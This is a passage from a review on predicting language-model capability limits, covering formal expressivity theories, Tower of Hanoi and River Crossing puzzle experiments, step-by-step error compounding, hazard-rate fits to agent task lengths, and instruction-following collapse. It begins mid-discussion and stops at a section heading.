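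The theories look better on small models, where C-RASP predicted five more of the 19 tasks correctly than a constant guess did in the learning test. On seven of the tasks, every theory that applied made the same prediction, and all seven predictions were correct. On the 12 tasks where the theories disagreed, C-RASP and the constant guess were each right nine times, Star-free eight, AC⁰ and BAPO five each, and TC⁰ and MPC three each. The theories therefore distinguish the plainly easy tasks from the plainly hard ones, but none beat the constant guess where they disagreed.

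The best evidence that C-RASP has predictive value comes from longer inputs. Among the theories that cover all 16 tasks, it is the only one that beats the constant guess there, with 13 correct predictions to 10. One of those 13, for matching a single type of bracket at any depth, depends on one training run out of 135. If that run had failed, the score would have been 12 to 11.

The constant guess has an unfair advantage, because someone making a forecast does not know in advance that most tasks will turn out to be hard. Altabaa and colleagues chose the tasks partly because the theories made conflicting predictions about them, so the share of hard ones is not representative of tasks in general. Still, a theory's number of correct predictions is weak evidence that it can forecast failures unless that number clearly exceeds what a constant guess achieves on the same tasks. No theory's did on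 pretrained models.

Even when a theory correctly classifies a task as hard, it doesn't predict the problem size at which models start to fail. In the learning test, models solved the unlimited-depth bracket tasks with up to 64 pairs, but their accuracy on finding paths was already too low with eight points. Both kinds of task count as hard, and none of the theories predicts this difference.

### Majority

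Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all predict that majority is hard because their models of attention can select a few tokens but cannot average over all of them. Real attention can average over all tokens, and the small transformers learned majority at every size. Those trained on inputs of up to 32 bits also generalized to 256 bits.

The pretrained models, however, failed at majority on longer strings, as they did in the earlier tests of BAPO. BAPO's prediction about majority therefore holds for large language models but not for much smaller transformers, which can learn the task. This means the architecture does not explain the large models' failure. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, training data or the training method may matter, but they did not test these explanations.

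### Parity

Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP and sensitivity all correctly predict that parity is hard, but the first three can't explain why the small transformers failed. Those three concern expressivity, and they imply that no model of the kind they describe computes parity at every length. The transformers failed even on eight-bit strings, although there are only 256 of these and a model could store all the answers. With the largest training set, the transformers scored only 50% to 59% on examples they had trained on, so the difficulty wasn't only in handling longer or unfamiliar strings.

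The failure was therefore one of learnability. Of the seven theories, only sensitivity theory is about learning, and Altabaa and colleagues think it comes closest to identifying the cause. However, its theorem applies to very long strings, so it does not prove that eight-bit strings should be difficult. The result also depends on the setup. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 30 bits, although they discarded the training runs that failed.

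### Following repeated symbols

In *k-hop induction*, a model starts at the last symbol of a sequence, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol, and moves to the symbol just after it. It does this k times, then outputs the symbol it has reached. In the sequence d a c b d b, the model starts at the final b. The previous b is the fourth symbol and a d follows it, so one hop gives d. The previous d is the first symbol and an a follows it, so two hops give a. Many language models contain circuits, called induction heads, that perform a single hop.

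Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot solve this task for any k. The other applicable theories all predict that it is easy for a fixed k. The small transformers learned one hop at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations generalized from 32 symbols to 256. With two hops they succeeded only on sequences of eight symbols, and with three hops they never succeeded.

C-RASP therefore correctly predicts failure on two and three hops, but its explanation is doubtful. It classes the task as hard because its programs cannot choose which earlier token to read based on the current one. The trained models could do this, since they succeeded with one hop, but they did not learn to chain the lookups. Lack of depth probably does not explain the failure, because the models had four layers and a published construction uses three for two or three hops.

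Altabaa and colleagues also measured how much C-RASP is limited by only being able to count. Suppose a text lists L keys, each with a value of plus or minus one, and ends with a question about the value of one key. The counts in a C-RASP program cannot depend on which key the question names, so together they must distinguish all 2^L possible lists. Each count has at most L + 1 possible values, so the program needs at least L/log₂(L + 1) counts. For about a million keys, that is more than 52,000. An ordinary attention head can do this task with 22 numbers per token, because it can compare the question with each key.

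The same difference appeared in training. With 64 keys, transformers with ordinary attention were 100% accurate in every run. Transformers restricted to equal attention weights scored about 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

### When a change in training removes the failure

More data or a better training method cannot overcome a limit on expressivity, but it may remove a failure of learning.

The small transformers failed at checking whether a network contains a particular link when the researchers marked only the final answer as right or wrong during training. In a second version, the researchers put the question before the list of links and also trained the model on a label for each link, which showed whether it was the link in the question. The model then passed at every size except 128, where it narrowly missed the threshold. One model trained on up to 32 links generalized to 256. At least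 one of the five pretrained models, none of which had special training for this task, solved it at the largest size.

A forecast based on failures of learning can therefore become outdated when developers change the training data, even if the architecture stays the same. Theoretical work on how much data a task requires has only just begun. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) gives preliminary bounds on the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program.

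### The same tasks with reasoning

All seven theories describe a single forward pass, so Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main test. They also gave GPT-5 (August 2025) the same prompts with a medium amount of reasoning. It solved most versions of the tasks at size 128, the largest they tried, including many that every pretrained model had failed without reasoning.

The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all ones. On binary addition, GPT-5 hit its token limit on 3% to 25% of questions, depending on how the numbers were written. These counted as wrong answers, but leaving them out would not have changed the grade.

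## Puzzle experiments that raise difficulty until large models fail

The theories tested on small transformers do not cover models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as large models usually do. Researchers test these models on puzzles whose difficulty depends on a single number, such as the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and raise that number until the models fail. The rules stay the same at every size, so if a model solves the small versions, misunderstanding the rules is probably not why it fails the large ones.

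### Four puzzles from Apple

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row, with one empty space between the two colors. They must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

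In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that does not reason at length. They also tested o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

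On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

The amount of reasoning grew with puzzle size at first, but unexpectedly began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. The decline was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a basic limit on how reasoning scales, but the experiment does not show what would have happened if the models had kept reasoning. A forecaster using a token budget still has to allow for models that stop long before reaching it.

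### Tower of Hanoi and the length of the answer

With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Claude's accuracy was under 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

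Part of this steepness comes from measuring difficulty in disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But if Claude had the same small chance of error at every move, a success rate of 80% on the 127-move puzzles would imply about 64% on the 255-move ones. It solved almost none of those, so the drop is a capability cliff even when measured in moves.

Critics objected that the answers were too long. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models abbreviate long solutions and that the grading counts this as a collapse. The prompt also lengthened the output by requiring models to list every move in both their reasoning and their final answer. If a move takes about ten tokens, writing the list twice takes about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, which exceeds the token limit. For eight disks it takes only about 5,000, so the limit cannot explain the collapse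 there.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the results for more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Abbreviation would not produce wrong moves that early. But with 12 disks, Claude made its first error before move 50, earlier than with ten, so the risk of an error does not depend only on how many moves the model has written.

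Another objection was that models choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them more chances to make a mistake. The researchers tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30, although it had solved 44.1% of four-block attempts with random sampling. These results answer the objection, but they also show that a collapse point can change a lot even when the puzzle and the model stay the same.

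### River Crossing and the number of moves

Claude failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Its first error came as early as the fourth move. The table compares this with other puzzles. The third column gives the state size, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible positions.

| Puzzle | Moves needed | State size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | 7 bits | Claude fails |
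| Checker Jumping, 4 of each colour | 24 | 9.3 bits | Reasoning models collapse |
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 7.9 bits | Claude nearly always succeeds |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 127 | 11.1 bits | Claude succeeds in under 80% of attempts |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 12.7 bits | Claude almost never succeeds |

Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose within each puzzle, but the number of moves was a poor guide to accuracy across different puzzles. A forecaster who had measured Claude on the Tower of Hanoi and assumed that either compositional depth or state size sets the limit would have wrongly expected it to solve River Crossing easily.

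Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few large River Crossing puzzles because such puzzles are rare on the web. They conclude that computational complexity alone cannot predict which puzzles a model will solve, and that their difficulty scale is useful mainly for comparing versions of the same puzzle. They reject the explanation that River Crossing requires more searching, since there are far fewer possible 11-move sequences than 255-move ones.

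But a solver who knows the method can complete the Tower of Hanoi without searching. Every second move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle, and the move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve that disk. River Crossing has no such familiar rule, so the solver has to try out crossings and check who would be left with whom. The number of moves in the solution doesn't measure this work. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* makes the broader criticism that the Apple team overlooked mundane explanations of this kind. The experiment cannot separate the effect of needing to search from the effect of lacking training examples, because the two puzzles differ in both.

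The original experiment also included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that no sequence of crossings works with six or more pairs and a boat for three. That reply was right on this point, although the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses it as a joke full of mathematical errors. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The correction has little effect on their main result, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

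### Following a given method

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that models had probably memorised this famous algorithm already, so the prompt added nothing new. The researchers then repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again found no meaningful improvement.

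The second test is less convincing because the algorithm in the Checker Jumping prompt tries possible moves and undoes those that lead nowhere, so the models still had to search. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence that knowing a method is not enough to carry it out hundreds of times without an error.

A model that answers with a short program, or runs one, does not have to carry out the moves itself. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it means the collapse points do not apply to a deployed model that can run code. A later study, described in the next section, completed a million moves without an error by splitting the Tower of Hanoi among many model calls.

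### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how much difference tools make. They tested 12 models on eight kinds of task that require an exact record of a changing state. One was to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, where the shortest solution took between 5 and 60 swaps. Others included tracing variables through Python code, evaluating circuits of logic gates and finding bugs in real software. In the main comparison, the models that could use tools were 86% to 94% accurate with them and 24% to 42% accurate with written reasoning alone.

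Without tools, accuracy fell from 78% at a depth of 10 steps to 34% at 30, and was close to chance beyond 50. This decline is much more gradual than the sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi. Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the *deterministic horizon*. For their main models, this horizon was between 19 and 31 steps. Small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were at the lower end, and models about nine times larger reached 28.

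Guo and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the attention mechanism and that training cannot remove it. Training on solutions of the ideal length improved results by only 3.2%, and asking the models to reason for longer improved them by 0.9%. The models' results also correlated strongly with one another, at 0.81 to 0.91. However, they would also correlate strongly if some problems were harder for every model, or if the developers had used similar training data.

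Their theorem about attention does not predict the horizon either. Based on unofficial estimates of GPT-4o's size, the theorem allows the model to distinguish about 2^11,275 states. Following 16 items through 50 rearrangements requires about 2^2,212, well within that limit. The researchers calculate the horizon from a particular model's error rate and how quickly that rate rises, so a forecaster would need to test the model first.

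Other experiments contradict a fixed limit of around 30 steps. In Apple's tests, reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves. In Lee's test of people swapping rooms, three models from 2026 tracked 1,000 swaps in all five documents without running code. Guo and colleagues name composing rearrangements as a typical task for their theory, so the theory should cover Lee's test. Their range of 19 to 31 describes the models and tasks they measured, but not transformers in general.

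### Three tasks with the same number of steps

Comparing collapse points across tasks is easier when the same experiment varies the number of steps in the same way for each one. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, did this with three tasks of 5 to 50 steps:

- In the grid task, the model rotates, shifts or swaps the entries of a grid with three rows and three columns.
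- In the variable task, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits.
- In the alliance task, each step adds an alliance or rivalry between two of ten agents, and the model has to work out every other relationship that follows.

Each of five models attempted every task 40 times at each length, for a total of 6,000 trials. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a specialised reasoning model.

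On the variable task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% at five steps to 55% at 50. On the grid task, it fell from 58% to 10% over the same range. On the alliance task, it fell from 35% at five steps to 5% at ten, and every other model scored zero from ten steps on. Asking models to write out the state more fully did not raise the limit.

Chapra and colleagues summarise each combination of model and task by the probability of getting one step right. Assuming that this probability stays constant, it gives the number of steps at which accuracy would reach 50%:

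| Model | Variable task | Grid task | Alliance task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 15 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 1.5 | Too low to estimate |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 1.9 | Too low to estimate |

The figures below 5 and above 50 are extrapolations beyond the tested lengths, and some are somewhat optimistic. For example, the fitted value for Claude on the alliance task implies 48% accuracy at five steps, but Claude scored 35%.

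For the three strongest models, the 50% length depended more on the task than on the model. Each model's 50% length varied by a factor of 6 to 11 between tasks, while the three models differed by a factor of 1.1 to 3.9 on any one task. The Apple results are similar. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 collapsed within one disk of each other on the Tower of Hanoi, which is a factor of about two in moves. Claude collapsed at 255 moves on the Tower of Hanoi and at 11 moves on River Crossing. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the main models' horizons differed by a factor of only 1.6.

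This holds only for models of similar ability. Including the two weakest models raises the spread on the variable task to a factor of 35. In Lee's test with 1,000 swaps, some models solved every document and others solved none. A forecaster can therefore use one model's collapse point as a rough guide to a similar model on the same task, but not to the same model on a different task.

Some of the variation between tasks comes from how the designers count steps. A single step in the alliance task can change many of the 45 relationships among ten agents, so it may take far more work than updating a variable. State size does not explain the difference between the other two tasks. The grid has 362,880 possible arrangements (18.5 bits) and the variables have 604,800 possible settings (19.2 bits), yet Claude's 50% length was more than five times greater on the variables.

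### Difficulty that does not come from length

Some problems become harder without becoming longer. In 3-SAT, a problem with few conditions per variable usually has many solutions, so one is easy to find. Very many conditions soon contradict each other, so it is easy to show that no solution exists. The hardest large random problems lie in between, at about 4.3 conditions per variable. With 200 variables, a problem with 850 conditions is therefore usually harder for standard algorithms than one with 1,700, although it is half as long.

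Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, used this ratio to measure the difficulty of one of nine puzzles. The others included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. They tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was high on easy versions, then fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The size at which accuracy fell depended on the puzzle, and doing better on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

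Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on familiar patterns, and argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually. Neither inference is safe, because an exact algorithm with a fixed memory also fails abruptly when the memory is full, as in the copying task. A constant error rate per move can also produce a fall that looks abrupt if difficulty is measured in disks, since each disk doubles the number of moves. Utsho and colleagues also define the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls most steeply. Even a gently declining curve has such a place, so finding it does not establish that accuracy fell abruptly.

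Tasks can also be ranked by the kind of memory they need, as in the Chomsky hierarchy. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, which has 115 tasks covering every level of the hierarchy. In one task, the model decides whether a string such as "aaabbb" consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's. In another, it produces such a string. The model also writes down each step of the machine that would do the task, including the contents of the machine's stack or tape, and a program checks the result.

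Large models did worse at higher levels of the hierarchy. Delétang and colleagues had found no such order in small transformers without written reasoning. The difference may arise because a model that writes out a stack can use its own text as memory, which makes it more like the machines in the hierarchy. However, harder tasks also led to longer reasoning, so the result does not prove that the type of memory causes the failures. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving with extra computation and reached no firm ceiling, but reliable performance would take an impractical amount of computation. This suggests that, on these tasks, models reach a practical limit on computation before any limit on what they can do in principle.

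Accuracy can fall gradually, rather than collapse, as a structure gets deeper. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked three model families questions about nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed," with up to six levels of nesting. Without reasoning, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line, from about 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. These figures are averages over six types of question, so they could hide a sharper fall on some of them.

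They also gave the models sentences with the same grammar but an implausible meaning, such as mailmen seating waiters. Models did worse on these from the third level on, and by the sixth the average gap was more than nine percentage points. A measure of grammatical structure would rate both versions equally difficult. As in the tests by McCoy and colleagues, models did better when the correct answer was the more likely text. The exception was questions about the consequences of an action, where models did worse on the plausible sentences.

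### When the designers' difficulty level is not enough

*ArgGYM*, the benchmark of formal argument problems, includes newer models and has 15 levels of difficulty. Qwen3.8 27B solved 50.0% of the problems in the first five levels and 28.7% in the last five, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57.5% and 35.0%. The level therefore seems to predict success, but it combines several properties, such as derivation length, the number of competing arguments and the amount of irrelevant material. This is consistent with the earlier finding that, in nearly all the tasks, knowing the level does not detectably improve a forecast once those properties are known. *ArgGYM* describes the levels as increasingly rich in structure but does not claim that they are equal steps in difficulty.

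Changing a rule can affect accuracy as much as a difference of ten levels. Each problem uses one of two rules to decide which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. The first compares the last uncertain steps of the arguments. The second compares their weakest parts, so the solver has to examine each whole argument. Qwen3.8 27B solved 51.1% of the problems with the first rule and 27.2% with the second, a difference that a forecaster who knew only the level would miss.

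Training can also change the results considerably. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding answers that the benchmark's checker accepted. Its success rate on new problems, including levels it had never seen in training, rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Guo and colleagues gained only 3.2% from training, but they used different tasks and had the model imitate finished solutions. A small gain from one training method is therefore weak evidence that the architecture sets the limit.

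## Statistical models of how accuracy falls with length

Most of the puzzle experiments measured accuracy at a series of task lengths. A formula that fits accuracy on short tasks might also predict accuracy on longer ones. The simplest formula assumes the constant error rate described earlier, with independent errors and no recovery. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

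Under this assumption, small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step, that length rises to 693 steps, and with 99.99% it rises to 6,931. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) concludes that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

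### Errors inherited from earlier steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) was an early attempt to connect such errors with the structure of a task. It represents each task as a computation graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and arrows lead to it from the results used to compute it. The length of the longest path through the graph is the compositional depth of the chosen method.

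"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on, but it still failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. The intermediate results usually contained more errors inherited from earlier steps than new ones.

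They also proved a limit on success in long calculations. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right track with probability at most c per step. The chance of being right after n steps, sₙ, then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c,

so in the long run it cannot exceed c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the limit is 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. If a model can find and correct its mistakes, c may be much larger. At c = 10% the limit is 91%, so the theorem does not show that long calculations must fail.

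### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In 2025, Ord applied the assumption of independent errors to AI agents, measuring a task's length in minutes of skilled human work instead of steps. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at 50% of one-day tasks would succeed at 25% of two-day tasks. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. The fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

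People did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the same pattern would appear if the data combined people of different abilities, each with a constant risk.

Ord gave up the constant risk in February 2026, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which success at length t is

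exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it appears to fall as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gives k as about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

The difference matters most at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant risk puts the 99% horizon at 104 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at about six seconds. The curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. There isn't enough data to tell which is right, so neither gives a dependable 99% horizon.

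The apparent fall in risk may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. A single curve cannot rule this out, so Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks. If each task has its own constant risk, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long with the same risk. Across all tasks, the curve for two successes should then be the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of length. If the average risk falls during a task, the shift is at least one doubling, and if it rises, at most one.

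No model in METR's data had a shift clearly larger than one doubling, so there was no sign of a falling risk. The shift was clearly smaller than one doubling for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, which suggests a rising risk. The newer release gave mixed results, and the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and a long task behaves like a short one that continues longer. The shift would also be smaller than one doubling if tasks became harder for AI faster than they became longer for people. Separating these explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths.

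### A risk that grows with length

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, tested models on three repetitive tasks without letting them run code or use the web. The models replaced every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, added two numbers of equal length, and multiplied Pauli strings, which are sequences of symbols from quantum mechanics. A model can multiply each pair of symbols separately, but it must also keep track of an overall factor with four possible values.

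Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short inputs and then dropped quickly, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 items. Hou and colleagues fitted the formula

success = exp(−b N a^(N−1)),

where N is the number of items. The parameter b is roughly the chance of error when there is only one item. Each additional item multiplies the error rate of every item by a. If a is 1, errors are independent and their rate does not depend on length.

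The table below shows an invented case with b = 0.001 and a = 1.1. The last column assumes that the model does the task in separate blocks of ten, and that splitting the task and joining the results cause no errors.

| Items | Constant error rate (a = 1) | One answer (a = 1.1) | Blocks of ten (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| 30 | 97% | 62% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 19% | 91% |
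| 50 | 95% | 0.5% | 89% |

In this example, success falls from 99% to 1% as the length grows about eightfold, from 6 items to 49. With a constant error rate, the same fall would take a 460-fold increase. Hou and colleagues also give a quick estimate of the length at which reliability collapses, 1 + ln(1/b)/ln a. The estimate here is 73 items, but success is already 50% at 33, so the full formula is better for forecasting.

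Accuracy on the letter task collapsed on long strings, which is a problem for forecasts based on compositional depth. Each letter can be replaced without knowing any of the others, so the depth is one step however long the string is. Of the three tasks, Hou and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on this one, so their GPT-5 results do not cover calculations with dependent steps.

They attribute the steep fall to attention, which lets an error in one token disturb all the others, and they derive the formula from a physical model of interacting magnets. The formula would fit equally well if errors were independent and, for whatever reason, more common in longer tasks, so a good fit does not confirm this explanation.

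Splitting the task provided a better test of the formula. If the error rate did not depend on length, four blocks of ten would succeed as often as one block of forty. Hou and colleagues fitted a and b to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash when multiplying Pauli strings in one piece, then predicted their accuracy with the work split into two and three pieces. Pro's results closely matched the predictions. Flash's results matched when the overall factor was ignored but were worse than predicted when it was included in the scoring. Hou and colleagues attribute this shortfall to errors in dividing and recombining the work.

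### Errors that provoke further errors

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions specified every step, so the model did not need to plan.

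All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers also scored each turn separately, giving credit for a correct addition even if the previous total was wrong. This accuracy also fell, so new mistakes became more frequent as the conversation went on.

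To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose. The conversation was the same length each time, so the errors themselves caused the decline. Making models larger did not remove the effect.

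Training models to reason removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations of the text. The models also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns or refer to their earlier answers when working out a new one. For models without this training, deleting the history reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

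Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. Sinha and colleagues found that, with reasoning, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each step had a constant chance of error, GPT-5 would make one error in about 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540, so both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps.

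Hou and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy fell steeply in reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two findings are compatible because Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's earlier answers, while Hou and colleagues looked at a single long answer. A model may be unaffected by errors in its earlier answers and still make more errors per item as one answer gets longer.

### Many instructions at once

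Length can also mean the number of conditions an answer must satisfy. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that followed one to 12 instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Ordinary programs checked compliance with every instruction, so no model had to judge the answers.

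The average share of instructions that models followed fell gradually as the number of instructions, k, grew, and was about 72% × 0.922^(k−1). The chance of following all of them fell much faster. At eight instructions, models followed 41% of individual instructions but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of following every instruction at seven instructions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

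Failures on different instructions were nearly independent. The average association between pairs of instructions was 0.067, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two always fail together). The strongest associations arose when two instructions depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. However, each additional instruction made the others somewhat harder to follow. The error rate per instruction can therefore rise even when failures are nearly independent, so a rising rate does not imply that one failure causes another.

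Multiplying the pooled averages predicts poorly even when failures are independent. Eight independent instructions, each with a 41% success rate, would all succeed less than 0.1% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over different models. If one model always succeeds and another always fails, their average success rate is 50% both for each instruction and for all eight together.

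Vasileva's abstract for ICML 2026 describes an earlier version of the study, with 14 models and 30 types of instruction. It reports that performance fell exponentially and then levelled off at about 16%. A three-parameter curve predicted held-out results to within 1.4 percentage points. In the fuller version, the share of individual instructions followed levels off because some instructions, such as avoiding a forbidden word, remain easy in any combination. The rate at which models follow every instruction does not level off at a useful value and is below 2% by 11 instructions.

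The abstract also reports a test in which models had to select images that met several conditions. Failures in this test were strongly associated (0.89), apparently because a model that misperceived the scene got many conditions wrong at once. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that failures are independent without checking this for the type of task.

### Sharp drops created by scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual change look abrupt. This objection first arose in a debate about what happens as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that we therefore cannot predict it from smaller models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps in ability come from the choice of score (recounted in *Agentic Large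 Language Models*, 2026). Accuracy can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens that must all be right, and errors are independent. As the accuracy per token rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model improved steadily. The same arithmetic applies to capability cliffs, where task difficulty increases instead of model size.

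Much of the collapse in Vasileva's study is of this kind, because the chance of following each individual instruction falls only gradually. The objection explains less of the drop that Hou and colleagues found, because a constant error rate with all-or-nothing scoring would produce a much slower decline. It cannot explain Sinha and colleagues' single-turn results, where accuracy fell even though each step was scored separately. Running out of space in a fixed memory also causes a real, sharp drop, because the lost information limits performance under any scoring method.

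*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that smoother scores remove some of the sudden changes with model size, but not all. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into those that acquire an ability and those that do not.

A drop in accuracy caused by the scoring method can still matter in practice. If every step of a procedure must be correct, a user needs to know the chance of getting them all right. Per-step accuracy is more useful for forecasting because it changes more smoothly and can be measured on shorter tasks.

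### From one model to the next

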